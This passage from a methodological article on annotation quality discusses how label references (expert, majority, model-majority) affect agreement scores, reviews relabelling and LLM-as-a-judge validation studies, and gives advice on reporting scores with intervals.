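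Working alone, the two authors agreed on 75.7% of the items, a kappa of 0.49. After discussion they agreed on 93.2%, a kappa of 0.85. As with Stiennon's researchers, their opinions were no longer independent by then. But the direction of the changes suggests that the discussion improved the labels. In 69.3% of the changes, an author switched from "consistent" to "inconsistent", usually because the other had found a contradiction that the first had missed.

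The authors overturned between 6.2% and 21.2% of the original labels, depending on the dataset. One of these labels marked the sentence "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with a text that described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The true error rates could be higher, because nobody reviewed the items on which the models agreed with the original label.

This design also favours the two models. The published rates imply that the models disagreed with the original label on about 182 of the 640 items, and that the authors sided with them on about 84 of those, fewer than half. Even so, the models' joint accuracy rose from about 72% to about 85%. Deciding the same 182 items by coin flip would have raised it to about 86% on average, so the increase alone is not evidence that the models are better than reported.

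The authors' verdicts do contain information, however, because random verdicts would not have varied with the models' confidence. The more confident the models were, the more often the authors agreed with them, and when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the original labels the models disputed were wrong.

Nahum and colleagues then scored nine AI models against the original labels and the corrected ones. The table shows five of them.

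| Model | Helped choose the items to review | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 73% | 83% |
| PaLM2 | Yes | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | No | 74% | 83% |
| DeBERTa-v3, first trained on natural language inference | No | 87% | 87% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | No | 76% | 73% |

When Nahum and colleagues ranked the models by how well their scores separated the two classes, GPT-4 rose from third place to first and the plain DeBERTa-v3 fell from second to eighth. The other DeBERTa model stayed first when ranked by accuracy. The team explains that both DeBERTa models had been trained on labels from the same flawed datasets and had learned to predict "consistent" too rarely.

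That may be true, but the review could only change a label to the answer that GPT-4 and PaLM2 had given. Any model that tends to answer as they do would gain from the corrections, and GPT-4o is probably such a model. To separate the two explanations, the team would need to review a random sample of the items on which GPT-4 and PaLM2 agreed with the original label.

The paper also shows that a unanimous vote can be weak evidence that a label is correct. Three Mechanical Turk workers labelled each of 400 items. Their kappa was only 0.07, even after the team had rejected about half of all submissions for problems such as copied explanations. Of the texts that all three workers marked as consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected label. Contradictions take effort to find, so three people who don't look carefully will all answer "consistent". The team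 had deliberately recruited workers with minimal qualifications, and those who labelled more items did better.

### Auditing labels that nobody disputed

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, checked some undisputed labels. Their dataset contains 12,726 product descriptions written by AI, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". The program that generated a description also labelled the claim as correct, incorrect or unknown. Seven AI models, each using three different prompts, then acted as 21 judges. The team accepted the original label if the judges' majority vote matched it, which happened for 88.9% of the products. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases.

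To test the accepted labels, an expert checked 400 of them and overturned 12. The expert overturned none of the 100 labels on which all 21 judges had agreed and 4% of the 300 with split votes. The expert was unsure about six more, so the share of wrong labels in the whole sample is between 3.0%, if all six were right, and 4.5%, if all six were wrong.

These shares apply only to the sample, because unanimous labels made up a quarter of it but 40.8% of all accepted labels. Scarinci and colleagues therefore weighted the results and estimated that 2.4% of the accepted labels were wrong (0.592 × 4%). They had first estimated that the program's original labels were 92.6% accurate, assuming that all the accepted ones were right. After the audit, they lowered this estimate to 90.5% and estimated that the final labels, with the expert's corrections, were 97.9% accurate.

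The last figure may be somewhat too high. The audit found no mistakes in 100 unanimous labels, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 3.6%, but the paper's margin of error assumes a rate of exactly zero. At 3.6%, the final labels would be 96.6% accurate. The calculation also assumes that the expert decided all 1,416 disputed cases correctly. The expert could see the judges' majority label during the audit, which may have made agreement more likely.

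A second expert, who could not see the earlier labels, relabelled all 400 items. According to the paper, this expert gave the same label as the first on 395 items and overturned 5 of the judges' labels. These two figures are inconsistent, because if the first expert rejected 12 labels and the second differed from the first on only 5 items, the second must have rejected at least 7. The second check still suggests that few of the accepted labels were wrong, but both experts were researchers on the project and might have shared its assumptions.

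Another option is to have people label a sample from scratch, whether or not anyone disputed the existing labels. In *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026), two AI models used authors' replies to judge whether claims in peer reviews were well founded, and a person decided the cases on which the models differed. Two trained annotators then each labeled the same 300 of the 800 claims. They settled their few differences by consensus, and their labels matched the existing ones 90.3% of the time. This comparison includes claims on which both models made the same mistake, which a review of only the models' disagreements would have missed.

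### When reviewers cannot agree

When reviewers disagree about an item, the item may be ambiguous or the reviewers may have been careless. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, repeated an earlier review of suspicious labels on IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews. Five crowdworkers judged each text. The original label stood if at least three accepted it, and counted as a correctable error if at least three chose the same replacement. Otherwise, the item counted as having no agreement.

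Chong and colleagues had noticed that workers spent implausibly little time on the texts, so they added safeguards against careless and dishonest work. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on the film reviews and from 0.01 to 0.56 on the product reviews. The table shows what the new workers decided about items on which the earlier workers had not agreed.

| New result | Film reviews | Product reviews |
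|---|---|---|
| Original label upheld | 225 | 211 |
| Replacement agreed | 75 | 140 |
| Still no agreement | 252 | 79 |
| Total | 552 | 430 |

When better workers looked at the product reviews that had seemed unresolvable, a majority agreed on a label for more than 80% of them. The earlier workers were unreliable even when they agreed. They had agreed on a replacement for 302 labels, but the new workers upheld the original label in 117 of those cases.

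A split among reviewers is therefore poor evidence that both labels are defensible. It is better to ask them whether both are. If two reviewers independently answer "both defensible" and can state the case for each label, the item is ambiguous. If each insists on a different label, either could still be wrong.

### Separating mistakes from legitimate disagreement

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr, short for "variation versus error", to make this distinction. They chose 500 sentence pairs that earlier annotators of a natural language inference dataset had disagreed on. Four annotators labelled every pair, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. This produced 1,933 combinations of a label and a reason.

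At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and reasons for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason; otherwise, it remains.

One pair begins with the statement that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each. The second sentence is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." The annotators had given all three labels:

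- *Entailment.* One annotator had apparently read cents as dollars. All four people rejected this reason later, including its author.
- *Neutral.* Two annotators wrote that the text gives no maximum price. Everyone accepted both reasons.
- *Contradiction.* One annotator wrote that the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. The author later rejected this reason, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

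Under the VariErr rule, entailment and contradiction are both errors here. A rule based on the other annotators' opinions would have kept contradiction. A simple vote would have chosen neutral but could not have shown that one minority label came from a misreading and the other from an argument some people still found convincing.

Overall, annotators stood by 88.6% of their own reasons, and at least two of the other three annotators accepted 82.8% of the reasons. The average number of different labels per sentence pair fell from 1.76 to 1.50 after annotators withdrew their own mistakes, so much of the disagreement remained. It fell to 1.28 when the team kept only labels whose reasons the other annotators had accepted.

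Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 for the original labels to 0.50 after people withdrew some of their own, and to 0.69 for the labels that others accepted. Some of this increase, especially from 0.50 to 0.69, is automatic, because removing labels that other people reject leaves a more uniform set. The higher alphas are therefore weak evidence that the remaining labels are right.

Asking people to judge their own reasons, like relabelling, can't reveal a consistent misunderstanding of a category. It may also lead someone to give up a good minority reading after seeing three reasons against it. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose people's verdicts on their own reasons because they wanted a strict definition of error, and they leave the use of other people's verdicts to later work.

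The method can also help with disputes between an expert and a majority. A month or more after labelling, researchers can show the expert and the labellers the reasons on both sides, without saying who gave them. If the expert gives up the original label and the labellers keep theirs, the expert probably made a mistake. If both sides stand by their own reasons but also accept the other side's, both labels are probably defensible. If each side rejects the other's reasons, an outside reviewer still has to decide.

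### Two definitions of error

Chew and colleagues used the VariErr data to ask whether people make more mistakes on ambiguous items. They called an item ambiguous if at least one annotator accepted a reason for one label and at least one accepted a reason for another. They defined errors in two ways.

The first analysis treated the consensus label, the one whose reasons received the most approvals in the second round, as correct and counted an annotator who had given a different label as wrong. The odds of an error (the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error) were 9.05 times as high on ambiguous items as on the others. For a typical annotator, the fitted model implies an error rate of roughly 35% on ambiguous items and 6% on the rest.

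The second analysis counted annotators as wrong only if they later rejected their own reason. This time the odds of an error were lower on ambiguous items (odds ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.92). The implied error rates are about 6% on ambiguous items and 8% on the rest. Chew and colleagues suggest that annotators considered their own choices on ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed.

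The definitions themselves explain much of the reversal, because the same second-round judgments determine which items are ambiguous and which labels are errors. Suppose three annotators choose "neutral" and later stand by it, while the fourth chooses "contradiction". What happens next depends on the fourth annotator:

| | Fourth annotator stands by "contradiction" | Fourth annotator rejects it, and so does everyone else |
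|---|---|---|
| Is the item ambiguous? | Yes | No |
| Is "contradiction" an error against the consensus? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it an error by the annotator's own later judgment? | No | Yes |

An item counts as ambiguous whenever an annotator stands by a minority label, because both that label and the consensus then have support. The label is wrong according to the consensus but right by the annotator's own later judgment, so it raises the first error rate on ambiguous items. On an unambiguous item, nobody accepts any label except the consensus, so anyone who gave a different label must have changed their mind. These rejected labels raise the second error rate on unambiguous items.

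The first analysis strengthens this effect because it includes a second measure of error for every label. That measure counts an annotator who gave a minority label as wrong if they later stand by it, but not if they reject it. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations, and they describe it as a diagnostic, not a cause of error. The ratio of 9.05 is therefore not evidence that ambiguous sentences make people careless, nor is the 0.68 evidence that people label them more accurately.

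They also analysed who accepted whose reasons. The four annotators differed widely as judges, with a standard deviation of 1.08 on the model's scale, but only slightly as labellers, at 0.13. Some rejected many more reasons than others, whoever had written them. An annotator who rejects many of their own reasons may therefore be a strict judge rather than a poor labeller.

Chew and colleagues conclude that a separate truth for each annotator describes this task better than a shared truth. They found that certain pairs of annotators tended to accept each other's reasons, which fits that view. But they note that two people could also accept each other's reasons because they share a flawed shortcut or learned from the same examples. The items also varied (standard deviation 0.97) almost as much as the judges did, as one would expect if some sentences were harder to label. The study covered only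 four annotators and one task, so its evidence for individual truths is suggestive at best.

A team that wants to know whether ambiguity causes mistakes can avoid the overlap by using two groups of reviewers. One group decides which items are ambiguous before seeing any labels, and the other decides which labels are wrong.

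## Using and reporting the figures in AI evaluation and training

Before anyone has reviewed the disputed items, teams often have to use agreement figures to decide whom to hire, which labels to train on and whether a model can replace people. Whether they should measure agreement with experts or with the majority depends on the decision, and using the wrong reference can reverse that decision.

### Selecting labellers and training labels

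A company hiring people to apply its content policy as written should score applicants against the policy author's labels, once someone has checked those labels against the text. Scoring them against the majority's labels would favour applicants who share the majority's misreadings and penalise those who read the policy correctly.

An expert reference causes more problems for questions of opinion. If the company hires only people who agree with one specialist about what is offensive, its panel will reproduce that specialist's taste. Selecting people who agree with the majority would remove minority views. The company can instead check for carelessness using a few items with obvious answers, then recruit people who represent the population it cares about.

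Experts seldom have time to label a whole training set, so many teams train on majority labels. This works well for questions about facts and rules if the labellers' mistakes are mostly independent. A team can check this by having an expert label a random sample. If the majority keeps missing the same kind of serious problem, the model will learn to miss it too, and collecting more votes per item won't help. For questions of taste, training on one expert's labels would teach the model to predict that person's preferences.

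### Setting a human baseline for a model

To test whether a model performs at human level, researchers should score the model and people against the same reference, and neither should have contributed to it. Suppose three people label yes/no items, each is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Their majority is right on 78.4% of items, so a perfect model scores 78.4% against it. Each person scores 79.0%, because their own vote helps decide the majority, so the perfect model appears slightly worse than the people. If researchers instead score each person against the other two labellers, and the model against the same pairs, with half a point when a pair disagrees, each person scores 58% and the model 70%.

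Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that a model's score against a majority means little without a human score to compare it with, because individual people also disagree with the majority. Even with a human score, the right reference depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model is as accurate as people on matters of fact, the reference should come from experts with better evidence than those people had, because a majority reference would count the model's correct answers as errors wherever the majority was wrong. If the claim is that the model predicts what people typically think, the majority of a separate panel is a better reference, because an expert reference would count people's own opinions as errors whenever they differed from the experts' answers.

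When people disagree about a label, researchers can use the share who chose each answer as the reference. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested AI models on 300 TikTok posts related to a state election in Saxony. They used majority labels only for questions on which people mostly agreed, such as whether a post concerned Saxony. For the others, such as whether a post was intolerant, they ran each model five times and compared its share of "yes" answers with the share of people who had said yes.

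The choice of reference affected which model looked best. On the Saxony question, the largest version of Qwen 2.5 VL had an F1 score of 0.84 and the medium-sized version 0.40. On intolerance, the medium-sized version came closer to the human split, with an average squared error of 0.12 compared with 0.20 for the largest. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that benchmarks built only on consensus labels can overstate what models can do. Their method assumes that the human split reflects real differences of opinion, but carelessness can also produce a split.

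### Validating a model that acts as a judge

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, which grade other models' answers or label data in place of people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide whether such a replacement is justified when there is no answer key. It needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items:

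1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model, and the share who agree with the annotator left out.
3. Count how often the model's share is at least as high as the annotator's, and how often the annotator's is at least as high as the model's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, which allows for the model being cheaper.
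5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model is closer to the remaining annotators on 20 of 100 items, the annotator is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the model's rate is 85% and the annotator's is 80%. With no margin, the model does not win, because a lead of 5 points could easily be due to chance. With a margin of 10 points, the test only requires evidence that the model is less than 10 points worse, so the model wins. Researchers therefore need to set the margin before they see the results.

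Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method.

Omar's team adapted the idea for projects in which different people label different items. Their program repeatedly draws a random sample of items and, for example, three human labels for each. It then replaces one of the three with the model's label and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%, after allowing for chance. If people's alpha is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha with the model included must be reliably above 0.56.

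With the standard prompting method, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. When Omar and colleagues used the best of five prompting methods for each model, the number rose to 95. Developers who pick a prompt this way should run the final test on new items, because trying several prompts gives a model several chances to pass by luck. About 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where the human annotators' alpha is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little agreement among them for a model to preserve.

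Both tests use other annotators as the reference, so they suit a judge that will replace typical annotators, but they can't show that its labels are correct. A judge can pass by repeating the annotators' shared mistakes, or fail by correcting them. If the judge will replace a specialist, developers should compare it with an expert reference, which Calderon and colleagues allow for in a variant of their test. They also need a second specialist's score against the same reference, to show how closely a qualified person would match it. For questions of opinion, using an expert reference would reject a judge that reflects the public well but disagrees with the specialist.

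A judge can also pass the test overall while misrepresenting a minority of annotators. When that matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group.

### Items with more than one acceptable rating

The form of the question can hide what raters think, no matter who supplies the reference. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares a *forced choice*, where a rater picks one option, with a *response set*, where a rater marks every option they consider reasonable. If the instructions leave room for both "yes" and "no", a rater can mark both in a response set. The paper calls such a task underspecified and shows that a forced choice then captures less information than a response set.

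When raters must choose "yes" or "no" and split evenly, each side may think the other is wrong, or all the raters may find both answers reasonable and pick one arbitrarily. The labels are the same in both cases, but a judge that answers "yes" is acceptable to half the raters in the first case and to all of them in the second.

This can change which judge looks better. Suppose 60 of 100 items have one acceptable answer. On the other 40, people accept both answers but usually choose "yes" when they have to pick one.

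| Judge | Clear items right | Behaviour on the other 40 | Score against forced-choice majority | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45 of 60 | Always "yes" | 85% | 85% |
| Y | 55 of 60 | "Yes" on 20, "no" on 20 | 75% | 95% |

X ranks first when scored against the majority only because it copies people's arbitrary choices, and Y makes a third as many real mistakes as X. Scoring against a single expert who had to choose one answer per item would cause the same problem, so developers should collect response sets from experts as well as crowds, at least on a sample.

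### Using a majority of models as the reference

Some researchers use models to produce the reference too. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (de-Marcos, Goyanes and Domínguez-Díaz, 2026) describes a protocol for text collections too large for people to label. Several models label each text, and the most common label becomes the reference. The protocol then estimates each model's skill by how often it agrees with that reference.

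The team tried this with 11 models on 1,000 texts from each of four human-labelled datasets. The models' majority matched the human label on 98.5% of encyclopedia entries, 95.2% of film reviews, 87.4% of news items and 78.4% of scientific citations classified by purpose. The majority did well on the easier tasks, but the team describes the result as an approximation rather than the truth.

| Model | Agreement with the models' majority on news | Agreement with human labels on news |
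|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 97.4% (1st of 11) | 86.2% (6th) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96.9% (2nd) | 84.6% (9th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.6% (10th) | 91.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5 nano | 89.7% (11th) | 81.4% (11th) |

Gemini 2.5 Flash differed from the majority on about 64 of the 1,000 news items, and it matched the human labels on about 39 more items than the majority did. It must therefore have matched the human label on at least 39 of those 64 items, while the majority matched it on at most 25. Without human labels, the protocol would have counted all 64 differences as signs of lower skill.

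The models' alpha on the news items was 0.90, well above the protocol's 0.8 threshold for strong reliability, yet the majority differed from the human labels on one item in eight. Each model's own vote counts towards the reference, but one vote in eleven makes little difference. The bigger risk is that models trained on similar text make the same mistakes. The human labels may also contain errors, as de-Marcos and colleagues acknowledge, and Gemini may simply divide business news from technology news in the way the dataset does. We can't tell from the models' votes which explanation is right.

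Some published datasets already use the majority vote of several language models as labels. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) used this method to label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election for conspiracy claims, hate speech, satire and other features, and compared the models with crowdworkers on 1,000 posts. Alpha averaged 0.70 for the best combinations of models and 0.62 for the best sets of human labels. This shows that the models agreed with one another more than the people did, but not that they were right more often. The models found 90% of the posts that people had marked as speculation but only 68% of those marked as satire.

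Anyone who evaluates a new model against labels decided by a vote that includes models should leave out the new model, and preferably others from the same developer. They should also have people label a random sample from scratch, including items on which all the models agree.

### Testing whether AI assistance improves labels

To test whether AI suggestions help labellers, researchers need reference labels that the suggestions could not have influenced. Suggestions can by themselves make labellers agree, so a majority vote of people who saw them will tend to make the assistance look helpful. Three studies show how much the choice of reference affects the result.

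In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to classify short excerpts from news articles as left, centre or right. Participants answered first alone, then again after seeing GPT-4o's label and explanation. The reference label for each excerpt was the political leaning that AllSides, a media-ratings organisation, assigns to the article's publisher.

| GPT-4o's label | Decisions | Matched the publisher's label before | Matched it after |
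|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the publisher's | 184 | 68% | 76% |
| Different from the publisher's | 188 | 26% | 18% |
| All | 372 | 47% | 47% |

The paper's text puts the final figure at approximately 50%, but the published counts give 173 matches out of 372 both before and after participants changed 51 answers. Of those changes, 19 moved to the publisher's label, 19 moved away from it, and 13 replaced one non-matching label with another.

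Longer explanations changed more minds without improving the score. People who saw a detailed explanation changed 37 of 186 answers, compared with 14 of 186 for those who saw one sentence. Among the 37 changes, 14 moved to the publisher's label and 14 moved away from it. (GPT-4o produced the two kinds of explanation separately and gave different labels for 8 of the 60 articles, so length was not the only difference.)

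If the researchers had scored participants against the majority of the participants' final labels, the assistance would probably have looked helpful. Agreement among participants (alpha) rose from 0.18 to 0.28, and their agreement with GPT-4o rose from 61% to 72%. Their confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not GPT-4o matched the publisher's label.

The publisher's label is a rough guide to what an excerpt conveys, because it describes the whole outlet. Two trained researchers matched it on 90% and 82% of the articles. Only a third of the articles came from centre outlets, but both researchers chose "centre" more often than that, and the published figures imply that participants chose it about half the time. A reference based on the researchers' judgment would therefore probably have given participants higher scores. Wang and colleagues kept the publisher's label partly because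 it came from outside their team and they had fixed it before the experiment. This makes it a fair reference for testing the suggestions.

In *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction and Data Annotation*, Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues (2025) studied a more factual task, in which three financial analysts answered questions about large banks from the banks' public documents. An earlier research team had produced reference answers through several rounds of review, and a member of that team judged whether each new answer matched.

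Without AI, the analysts matched the earlier team on 52.9% of their answers and took an average of 4.0 minutes per question. When they had to accept an AI tool's first reply, they matched on 58.9% and took 0.3 minutes. When they could ask follow-up questions or check the documents, they matched on 65.9% and took 1.2 minutes. The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so current tools may give quite different results.

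An expert reference is a good choice here because the answers depend on what the documents contain, and the earlier team had spent far longer on them. A majority label wasn't possible because at most two analysts worked on any one bank. Even with more analysts, a majority would have been misleading in the condition where they had to accept the tool's first reply, since it would mostly have been the tool's answer. Some of the improvement measured against the expert reference may still have come from seeing the questions twice, because the analysts worked interactively on questions they had already put to the tool at least two weeks earlier.

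The reference causes more serious problems in *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal. Six people labelled each video, three with suggested segments and three without, and the reference was the consensus of all six. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, people with suggestions scored 0.64 against the consensus and people without them scored 0.63. Agreement within the groups was 0.67 with suggestions and 0.62 without.

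Half of the votes in the reference came from people who had seen the suggestions, so any distortion of their judgment would have affected the reference too. The nearly equal scores are therefore not enough to support Gutiérrez and colleagues' conclusion that the suggestions did not distort people's judgment. Suppose three unaided labellers are right on every yes/no item, while three others copy suggestions that are no better than coin tosses. All six agree on half the items and split 3–3 on the rest. If a tie counts as half a point, both groups score 75% against the consensus.

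The suggestions may well have been harmless, but a fair test would score both groups against experts or a separate panel who had not seen the suggestions. People took 23% less time on average with suggestions, and this figure does not depend on the reference.

### Reporting the scores

Labelling studies can follow the FDA's distinction between accuracy and percent agreement by calling a score "agreement with the expert" or "agreement with the majority", and using "accuracy" only when the reference is good enough to stand in for the truth. In its guidance, the FDA also asks manufacturers to describe the reference, explain why they chose it and discuss its limitations. A labelling study can do the same by reporting who produced the reference labels, what evidence they had, whether they had seen any AI suggestions, and whether a labeller's own vote counted towards the majority.

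If a study has both expert labels and majority labels, it should report agreement with each on the same items, along with the share of items on which the two differ. Readers can then see how much the choice of reference could change the result.

A single percentage can hide a labeller's failure to find a rare label, as with the careless labeller who called every comment harmless. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of labels and report agreement separately for each reference label, as both fractions and percentages.

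Anyone reporting these percentages should also state whose labels are the denominator. In the ten-answer example, the expert called four answers serious, and B agreed on two of them (50%). B called only those two answers serious, so the expert agreed with 100% of B's serious labels.

Every score needs an interval that reflects the choice of both labellers and items. A program can draw random samples of items and labellers thousands of times, allowing repeats within each sample, and recalculate the score each time. If the reference is a majority vote, the program should also resample the voters and recalculate the majority for each draw. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these scores.

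The bank study shows why uncertainty estimates should account for differences between labellers. If all the answers were independent, the 13-point gain from interactive AI use would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 24 points. But the three analysts' individual changes were +12, +42 and −6 points. Treating the three as a sample of analysts gives an average gain of 16 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to +76. This interval comes from a standard formula because resampling works poorly with only three people. The study therefore gives some evidence about these three analysts but very little about analysts in general.

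Studies that give partial credit should also publish the credit for each pair of labels and the score of the best constant answer.

Readers need to know how many items the researchers planned to use, how many they used and why they left any out. For unclear results, the FDA suggests reporting the score twice, counting them one way and then the other. Botti and colleagues left out 20 answers that the judge had rated unclear. If all 20 came from the interactive condition and were wrong, that condition's score would fall from 65.9% to 59.1%, almost the same as the score for accepting the tool's first reply.

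A report on the ten-answer example could read:

> Labellers A and B rated the severity of ten chatbot answers as none, minor or serious. There are no verified labels, so the scores measure agreement and do not show which labeller is more accurate. One specialist supplied the expert reference, and five other people supplied the majority reference. A agreed with the expert on 8 of 10 answers (80%, 95% interval 50–100%) and with the majority on 6 (60%, 30–90%). B agreed with the expert on 7 (70%, 40–100%) and with the majority on 9 (90%, 70–100%). A scored 10 points higher than B against the expert (interval −20 to 40), and B scored 30 points higher than A against the majority (0 to 60). The intervals come from resampling the answers and do not reflect the choice of specialist, voters or labellers. With half credit for labels one step apart, A scored 80% against the expert and 70% against the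 majority, and B scored 85% and 95%. B scores higher than A against the expert if those labels get more than a third of full credit. Giving every answer the same label would score at most 40% against the expert and 50% against the majority, or 65% and 75% with half credit. The expert called four answers serious; A also called three of them serious, and B two. The majority called two serious; A also called one of them serious, and B both. The references differ on two answers, which the expert called serious and the majority called minor. Nobody has reviewed those two answers, and all ten answers count towards every score.
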